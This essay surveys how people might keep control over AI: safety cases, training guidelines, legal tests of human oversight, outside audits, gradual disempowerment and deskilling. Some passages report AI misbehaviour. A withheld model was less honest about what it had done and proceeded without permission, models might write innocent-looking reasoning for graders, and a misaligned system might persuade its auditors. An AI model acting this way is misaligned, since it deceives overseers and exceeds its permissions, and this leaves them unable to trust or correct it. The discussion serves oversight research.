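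Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, which counts in their favour. But a bank that has tested its coding agent thoroughly must test it again whenever the developer changes the model.

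### Safety cases

Because each safeguard is only partial, somebody has to judge whether they are enough together. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The builder has to make the argument, and a reviewer can challenge it step by step.

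OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI would like these documents to be full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

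OpenAI's September guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends keeping records that agents can't alter and hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. If graders scored the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the argument. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, so inattention by the overseers halts the run.

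But those three people all work for OpenAI. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgment while under heavy pressure to approve, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He also argues that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the second objection because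 they apply during training, but they don't address the first.

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) helps explain why it is so hard to show that an AI system is controllable. Safety engineers first define the system and the conditions it will operate in. A lift engineer knows the shaft and the maximum load, but a general-purpose agent may work in a bank today and a hospital tomorrow, and its users will find tasks for it that the developer never listed. A safety case is therefore more convincing for a payment agent with three permissions than for the model it runs on, so limits on use are part of the evidence that a system is controllable.

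### Whom the system obeys

Suppose the managers of an emergency department tell its triage software to move privately insured patients up the list. The software complies, records the change and would reverse it on request. It is aligned with the managers, corrigible and under their control. The patients have no say in how it ranks them and may never learn of the change. Technical safeguards can keep a system doing what its operator wants, but they can't make the operator accountable to anyone else. The standard for a safety case also depends on whose judgment counts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide which risks other people should accept.

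A system could also become too capable for its operator to control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under their proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building anything more powerful, and the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

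They suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Developers can calculate it during training, which makes it more practical than asking whether an unfinished model will outperform all humans. But it is a poor measure of the skills that agents gain from reinforcement learning. The proposal also brings OpenAI, one of the leading developers, close to those who would limit development, although the company wants to keep building more capable systems as safeguards improve.

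Even good safeguards work only if people keep using them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argues that even if researchers solved alignment completely, competition would still push people to give AI more and more authority, because each handover would have local benefits. A hospital, for example, could buy triage software that accepts every correction, then save money by no longer employing a nurse to make corrections.

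## The case for control through law, institutions and trained overseers

People who look to law and institutions for control think that most of the choices that matter are organisational rather than technical. For example, a hospital might buy triage software and then let go of the nurse who corrected it. Engineers can't prevent that by designing better software, but a regulator could require the hospital to keep her, an insurer could charge more if it didn't, and a patient could sue. People who hold this view expect humans to stay in control if organisations have good reasons to employ people who can step in, and if outsiders can check that they do.

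### AI as "normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a well-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI normal because they think that people and organisations will decide what it changes, and that the changes will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

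They expect this because a better model changes little until somebody turns it into a product and firms reorganise their work around it. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the production line. Counting users can also exaggerate how far a technology has spread. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

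Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the software company Epic, to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

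Narayanan and Kapoor reject two extremes: relying on alignment and leaving safety decisions to the AI while it runs, and having a person approve every action. The second uses up most of the time that automation was supposed to save, and they predict that the approver will then approve actions without real scrutiny, or that the firm will lose to a rival with a less safe system. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong, and engineering safeguards such as circuit breakers. They think more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from making things to running the machines that make them. They expect firms to pay for most of this control without being forced to, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

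That prediction seems to conflict with their warning that a careful firm may lose to a careless one, but both can be true if firms lose money from some failures and not others. The wholesaler whose agent pays a fake invoice loses money and has a reason to tighten the agent's limits. An employer whose hiring software rejects Black women may never notice any loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies neglected safety when other people were harmed by it, and they argue that companies stop competing this way once regulation makes them pay for the harm.

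Narayanan and Kapoor's modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped cause these results. A handful of companies is too small a sample to prove that, and by their own account Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulators caused part of the result they credit to the market. They also leave out military AI, although armies have no customers who can switch to a competitor.

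### How Narayanan and Kapoor have updated their view

Coding agents have spread much faster than electric motors did. But in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that even software companies have hardly begun the slowest stage, reorganising around the technology. He compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who leave the lifting to the machine and stay in control by understanding and operating it.

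Narayanan's team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He considers an agent reliable if it performs consistently, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and fails in ways people can repair. If an agent with 70% accuracy succeeds at the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten at everything, it is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people.

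This supports the view that firms still have a practical reason to keep people involved, but that reason weakens as reliability improves, as Narayanan hopes it will. He also limits his claim more openly than before, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. And he no longer sounds as if he is relying mainly on the market. He said that keeping AI from owning and running companies will take policy, politics and "a lot of hard work".

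In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce first. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means strengthening the hospital's defences rather than restricting which models companies may release. They think restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. But resilience needs legislators and agencies to act together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which their critics also want.

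### Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about control partly because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. In chess, machines are so much better than people that a human partner can hardly add anything. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, because people already do many of them about as well as the tasks allow. They name forecasting and persuasion as two examples, which readers can use to check the claim.

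"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. In 2026, an AI won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by a forecasting website. This counts against the prediction but doesn't disprove it, because the winner of one tournament may have been lucky, and finishing ahead of the other entrants is different from clearly beating a trained team with its own tools. If AI systems keep winning, the prediction will be defensible only for such teams.

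Their prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of the broader question of whether AI is more persuasive than humans, with 18,978 conversations in four experiments. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after an online chat with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 points further than the winners of a three-week persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

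The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, about 50 words at a time instead of nearly 300, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI seems to win mainly because it can supply more information faster. In the last experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

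None of this refutes the prediction as worded. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that charity experiments prove little, since people often give to charity anyway. They had also said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human limits such as impatience, and slow typing might be another. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That claim goes too far for persuasion. A direct test would have to measure whether an AI can talk people into something plainly bad for them, like sending their savings to a stranger.

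The results count more heavily against the reasoning behind the prediction. If people were already about as persuasive as anyone can be, world champions with weeks to prepare shouldn't lose to a chatbot. Self-interest is also a poor safeguard when the person being persuaded is an overseer, because someone else may bear the harm. If triage software convinces the doctor that the old man can wait, she can act against his interests without acting against her own. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system might use persuasion on the people assigned to audit it. A hospital could take one precaution from their experiment and restrict the software to short explanations, though nobody has shown that this helps doctors catch its mistakes.

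Narayanan's July keynote and the May essay don't mention either prediction. In the keynote, he repeated the general idea that people are already close to the limit in a surprising number of tasks, and gave long-range weather forecasting as his example.

### Layers of oversight

If much of future work is controlling AI, organisations need to know what that work involves. Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law set out to describe it after a seminar in Germany in 2025. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), separates the *task layer*, where people and AI do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people watch that work and intervene.

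One example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans. The task layer contains the software, which highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a bleed, and the radiologists or emergency doctors who read the scan and decide on treatment. It also contains the hospital's protocols and computer systems. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, safety officers who check whether the software is getting worse, and the records they rely on. It also includes the time the hospital gives them for this work, so a hospital that appoints a senior radiologist but gives her no time for audits has an easily identified gap in its design.

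Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often has to happen at three levels:

| Oversight | What the overseer looks at | Example from the head scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One result, before it does harm | A radiologist corrects the AI's report on a patient |
| Systemic | Patterns over days or weeks | A developer notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the model |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining |

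Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software begins to miss small bleeds in elderly patients. A radiologist who spots one can correct that report, but she may treat it as an isolated error. A safety officer who sees eleven such corrections in a month can tell that something has changed. The hospital's governance committee can then stop using the software for elderly patients, and the clinical lead can report the fault to the company that made it. If the radiologist's corrections don't reach the safety officer, the hospital will keep correcting individual reports without addressing the fault.

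Gaube and colleagues describe oversight at every level as the same cycle of monitoring, judging the risk, deciding and intervening. An overseer can fail at any point, for example by overlooking a warning on a crowded screen or misreading it.

They also wrote a template for organisations to fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. The template is good at exposing such mistakes on paper, but Gaube and colleagues haven't shown that hospitals that use it misdiagnose fewer patients. They acknowledge that people are bad at watching for rare events, that productivity targets reward quick approval, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to oversee it. Real-time oversight may not be feasible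 for systems made up of many interacting agents.

### Four legal tests

The law has to specify when a person's involvement counts. Herbert, the fictional executive who rejected April on the advice of biased software, is a useful case for comparing possible answers.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect them, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. A firm could argue that the rule doesn't cover April because Herbert had the final say. Courts have made such arguments harder to win. In the SCHUFA case, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Otherwise a lender could escape the rule by having a clerk act on the score.

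The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version, and the test is now whether there was "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, expects a reviewer to be more than a token presence. The reviewer should weigh the software's recommendation along with other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Herbert would not meet this standard if he simply passed the recommendation on.

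Under a rule from California's privacy regulator, separate from the state's new law on dismissals, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This covers the authority, information and competence in the checklist for real control, but it doesn't require enough time, so a reviewer who could properly review ten applicants a day might be given 200.

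Under all these rules, a firm that properly involves a person can avoid duties it would otherwise owe to the people affected. It therefore has a reason to add a person, and to choose the cheapest one who meets the requirement. But a firm can't avoid Article 14 of the EU AI Act this way. Providers must build high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. The firm that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

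Employers and hospitals don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Employers and hospitals will install a good deal of software before those dates.

Even a perfect reviewer in Herbert's place might not have helped April, because her rejection looked reasonable on its own. The bias shows up only under systemic oversight, when somebody compares the results for hundreds of applicants. The three tests for individual decisions can't require such oversight, but Article 14 at least allows it.

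### Why approving each decision may protect people less

Baum and Laux trace this difference to the person's role. Someone in the loop, who must approve each decision, has a *constitutive* role, while someone on the loop, who can only step in, has a *corrective* one. Baum and Laux argue that real oversight is corrective. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and step in, and who is in a position to do so.

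A required signature doesn't necessarily protect people more than an optional intervention. A person who must sign everything is judging a process that she helps to run. If she slows down, the queue grows, and her colleagues complain to her rather than to the software company. Someone outside the process is freer to be critical and can choose what to examine.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the software reads 300 head scans a day and gets six wrong, and a radiologist has five hours to check them. If she must approve every scan, she has a minute for each and catches, say, a third of the errors, or two. If monitoring software instead picks out the 60 most doubtful scans, she has five minutes for each and catches, say, five sixths of the errors among them. She then catches 3.3 errors on average if the 60 scans include four of the six, but only 1.7 if they include two. In this example,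 supervision catches more errors than approving every scan only if the 60 scans include more than 40% of the errors.

Another weakness of supervision is that the software keeps running if the radiologist goes home sick. A hospital that moves from approval to supervision therefore needs someone on duty and a system that stops when nobody is. For a decision as serious as a suspected bleed, the hospital may want both approval and supervision, with one doctor approving each diagnosis and a senior colleague, who approves none, checking a sample.

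Baum and Laux recommend something similar when the only plausible overseer of a process is the person who runs it. Someone at the systemic or compliance level can then provide the independence that the operator lacks. Software can also help by flagging where the operator's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

Training doesn't guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who supervises software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. After years of use, her judgement of who is in danger has come to resemble the software's predictions. She still overrules it sometimes, but she is less and less likely to notice the patients it can't identify. The four legal tests would not detect this. The hospital might detect it by sometimes asking her to assess patients before she sees the software's prediction.

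### Outside checks on developers

A hospital can supervise how its doctors use a model, but it can't inspect the model during training or watch how the developer's own staff use it. People with access to the developer have to do those checks.

Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, so a company can't legally opt out when an audit becomes inconvenient. The value of an audit still depends on what the auditor may examine. An auditor who reviews only a company's written safety procedures might find them excellent even if its engineers ignore them. Requiring an audit also doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop anything, so a bad report leads to action only if a regulator, a court or the company's own board takes it up.

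In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator present during development and internal use could notice a problem months before an auditor who arrives just before release. But these evaluators can compel only what the company has agreed to, and the company can end the arrangement, although doing so after a public promise would be embarrassing.

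Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reports. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some effect, because a director who sits on a safety committee will find it harder to claim that nobody told her about a danger. A company that publicly claims to follow the accord while ignoring it might also be accused of deceiving customers or investors.

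How much an evaluator or auditor can achieve depends on whether the company can stop them from publishing what they find, who pays them, who can dismiss them and, most importantly, who must act on their warnings. The public may never see these terms. Suppose an embedded evaluator sees a kill switch fail during training, as one did at OpenAI in September. If she may tell only the company's managers, they decide whether training continues. Someone outside the company would have control over it if she also had to tell a regulator that could order a halt, but the accord gives no regulator that power.

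## The case that control erodes through voluntary adoption, and whether adoption can be undone

A regulator with the power to halt a training run protects the public only if it answers to the public. People who rely on law and institutions to control AI mostly assume it will. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that institutions will keep serving people once those institutions no longer need them. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

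### Why institutions have needed people

People influence large institutions in two ways. The more visible way is by voting, striking, boycotting and complaining. The other is through the work and money that institutions need from them. A government needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, and a company needs staff and customers, so both have to keep many people healthy, educated and fairly willing to cooperate, whatever their leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

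The argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks the machines couldn't do. If AI can do those too, workers may have no other work to move to. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

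All this depends on AI becoming a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every kind of mental work. Kulveit and colleagues don't say when that might happen, but they caution that wages may be a poor warning sign. In their simplified model, adapted from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise for some years while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

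For the state, the argument's main evidence comes from countries that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states. A government funded by oil has less need of its citizens' taxes and tends to listen to its citizens less. Taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. AI could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The comparison with oil is suggestive, but Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, and it still is one. A country with strong institutions may therefore be able to keep listening to its citizens even when it no longer needs their taxes.

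The least familiar part of the argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a cult that ruins its members tends to die out. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, an erratic personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and unrelated models later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical critique, accepts the general point that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and that this constraint disappears once AI can do their work.

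### How one loss leads to another

One objection is that these institutions restrain one another. If people lose their wages to AI, the state can tax the companies that run it and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. People would have enough to eat, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes, so the balance of power would shift toward the government. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

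The same links between institutions can also work in people's favour. Voters who still have influence can tax AI companies and use the money to pay for courts, newspapers and inspectors. Kulveit and colleagues say the links pass on good influence as readily as bad. Their argument therefore shows only that institutions could weaken each other, and they don't estimate how likely this is. They do quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, but that figure is one person's judgement.

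### Self-reinforcing dependence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society might become unable to stop using AI. Companies first use AI for emails and paperwork, then to run projects, departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, so companies need more AI to keep up. In time, nobody can remove AI from essential services without risking their collapse, and the people who once ran them have lost the skills to do so. The paper compares this to the power grid, which a country could switch off only by doing itself enormous harm.

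They offer reasoning rather than data, and the comparison with the grid is less alarming than they intend. People depend completely on the grid, but few would say that it controls their lives, because it doesn't decide anything. Dependence on AI threatens control when people also rely on it to make their decisions.

An organisation could lose the ability to stop using AI without noticing. Suppose a bank has 40 programmers who can maintain its payment software without a coding agent, and it would need at least 20 of them to stop using the agent. Each year, 15% of those remaining leave, and their replacements have only ever worked with the agent. After four years, 21 of the original 40 remain, and after five, 18. The bank loses the ability to work without the agent during the fifth year, even though no manager decided that it should and the software runs as well as ever.

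### A result that nobody chooses

A wholesaler or a hospital can keep control of its own decisions by not handing them to AI, but people's influence over their society also depends on which decisions others hand over.

Suppose a town has 50 employers of equal size, and its council gets 80% of its income from taxes on wages and the rest from taxes on profits. One employer replaces its staff with AI. The tax on its higher profits replaces the lost wage taxes, so the council's income stays the same, and the share from wages falls by only 1.6 percentage points. Once 40 employers have done this, wages provide only 16%, and the council has much more reason to please the owners of those 40 companies than everyone else in town. Each employer made a free and perhaps sensible choice, but none of them chose this shift in influence, and residents who never used AI lose as much influence as those who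 did.

So one person or firm can't protect that kind of influence by abstaining. But the argument gives people a reason to want limits that apply to everyone, because these would keep the council dependent on residents. It also suggests that some adoption will be hard to reverse, which is when economic models recommend the most caution. Kulveit and colleagues would consider requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work. But they expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a limit costs, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries that keep their limits may fall behind those that don't.

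### Whether owners and voters would keep their influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people might still live comfortably if nobody needed their work, as millions of pensioners already do, because they would own property and have legal rights. If AI systems ever earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can always build more computers. People would then own nearly all the wealth, and could tax whatever the AI systems had left. The paper concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest.

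Kulveit and colleagues answer that wealth may not protect its owners when an economy changes quickly. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example partly supports their critics, since many aristocrats stayed rich. It fits what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or energy because AI companies outbid them for land and electricity. Property rights also need a state to enforce them, so owners are safe only if the state is still willing to protect them. Even if owners are safe, that doesn't help the many people who own almost nothing, unless someone first gives them assets.

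*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a type of company for AI agents, with human owners, and considers whether such companies would speed up disempowerment. It argues that the remedy is political, because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue, but worry that politicians will come to depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Formal power can last for centuries after real power is gone. The British government still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how it spends them. English kings didn't lose that power quietly, though. Charles I fought a war with Parliament over how much power he had, and was executed.

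In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He notes that a lone person has almost no bargaining power if society unites against them. This rarely matters because societies rarely unite against anyone. He expects many competing AI systems with human owners, and sees no reason to think they would collude against people. But the argument he is answering doesn't require collusion. The 50 employers in the town, for example, never spoke to each other. Cowen's lone person may also be safe partly because police officers, judges and neighbours are people too, and might need the same protection one day.

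### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could restore some of the lost influence. Each person might have an AI delegate that argued for their interests and kept up with a fast-moving economy. Few residents now have time to read the town council's whole budget, but a delegate could read it, find the paragraph that closes a resident's bus route, and contact the 300 other people who use the route.

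However, a delegate helps only if it is loyal to the person it represents. If the company that built it also sells software to the council, residents have reason to question its loyalty. Even perfectly loyal delegates might not prevent the overall result. An employer who asked a delegate for advice would be told that replacing the staff would raise profits. That is good advice for that employer, but the other 49 would get the same advice. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system does exactly what it should.

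Delegates might also help the employers agree to keep a certain number of jobs, since they could bargain faster and more cheaply than people. Or they might bargain so cleverly for their own sides that the employers never reached an agreement. Nobody knows yet whether better representation makes collective problems easier or harder to solve, and the value of delegates depends heavily on the answer.

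### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts like this one for describing a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". He points out that they include only feedback that makes things worse. In practice, people form opinions about a technology, organise against it and sometimes change its course. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of what AI might do could also cause a sudden political break, long before AI could do it.

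Jedlička is right that the town's residents would notice mass layoffs and would probably do something about them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could make protest less effective, and that strikes lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs. Jedlička's argument makes an unopposed decline unlikely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Much may depend on when people object, since a strike by the bank's programmers would hurt the bank badly in its first year of using the coding agent but hardly at all in its tenth.

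Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the disagreement more testable. They argue that handing over authority, even a great deal of it, permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of getting it back. People may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. It therefore matters a great deal whether organisations that adopt AI can stop using it, which depends partly on what happens to their staff's skills.

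### What happens to doctors' skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI software in colonoscopies. According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared procedures done *without* the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). That is a drop of 6 percentage points,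 though allowing for chance, the true drop could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study can't show that the software caused the drop, because nobody assigned patients or doctors to it at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the patients or the season might explain the change. For example, if doctors had started using the software mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the other patients would have had fewer to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was similarly cautious in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

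Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the software. If so, they may have become less watchful without losing skill. The difference matters when withdrawing a system, because doctors may become watchful again in days but could take months to rebuild a lost skill.

A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), directly tested the effect of withdrawing AI software. It followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

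| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After the clinics removed it, neither group did significantly worse than at the start.

The less experienced doctors seem to have returned to their original detection rates when the software was removed, without having gained or lost skill. Their rate as a group rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3% at the end, but the doctors who had found the most growths from the beginning did most of the later procedures. If each doctor had simply returned to their original rate, the group would have found growths in about 36% of these patients.

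The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed. Even for the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth. A third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with such software later did better on measures of quality than doctors who had trained without it, but it included only six doctors.

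The evidence is therefore mixed. All of it concerns software that assists doctors who still steer the camera and look at the screen, so they keep practising. A nurse who stops ranking patients because software does it gets no practice, so her skill probably fades faster. The studies also don't show what happens after ten years, when some staff may never have done the job by hand.

### What makes withdrawal possible

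The Norwegian clinics lost little by withdrawing their software. The less experienced doctors lost the seven or eight percentage points it had added, and the experienced doctors lost nothing measurable. But the clinics had planned the removal from the start, every doctor had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and nobody had lost their job to the software. A hospital that had replaced its triage nurses with software would have to hire and train new ones before withdrawing it, while continuing to triage patients.

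Such a hospital could prepare while it still had the nurses. It needs a fallback that works without the software, even if that is only a printed triage protocol, a whiteboard and patient records that staff can open in another program. It also needs people who can still do the job, so each nurse might rank a few patients a week before seeing the software's ranking. And it needs to rehearse, which it could do by switching the software off for one shift a month, starting with a quiet one, and recording how long patients waited and what went wrong. Airlines similarly make pilots practise emergencies in a simulator.

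Preparation costs money every month and may never be needed, so it is an obvious thing to cut. Suppose each rehearsal takes two extra nurses at $600 a shift. Twelve rehearsals a year then cost $14,400. If the software failed and the hospital had no nurses who could do triage, it might need six temporary ones a day for 60 days, which would cost $216,000 at the same rate. On those figures, the rehearsals are worth their cost if they avoid that expense once every 15 years, even without counting harm to patients.

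This works for one hospital, but not for every hospital in a country at once. If the same fault forces them all to drop the same software in the same week, they will all ring the same agencies for nurses, and there won't be enough. A regulator could ask each hospital how it would cope if nearby hospitals had to drop the software too. It could also encourage hospitals to buy from different companies, so that one fault is less likely to affect them all.

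### How to tell that people are losing influence

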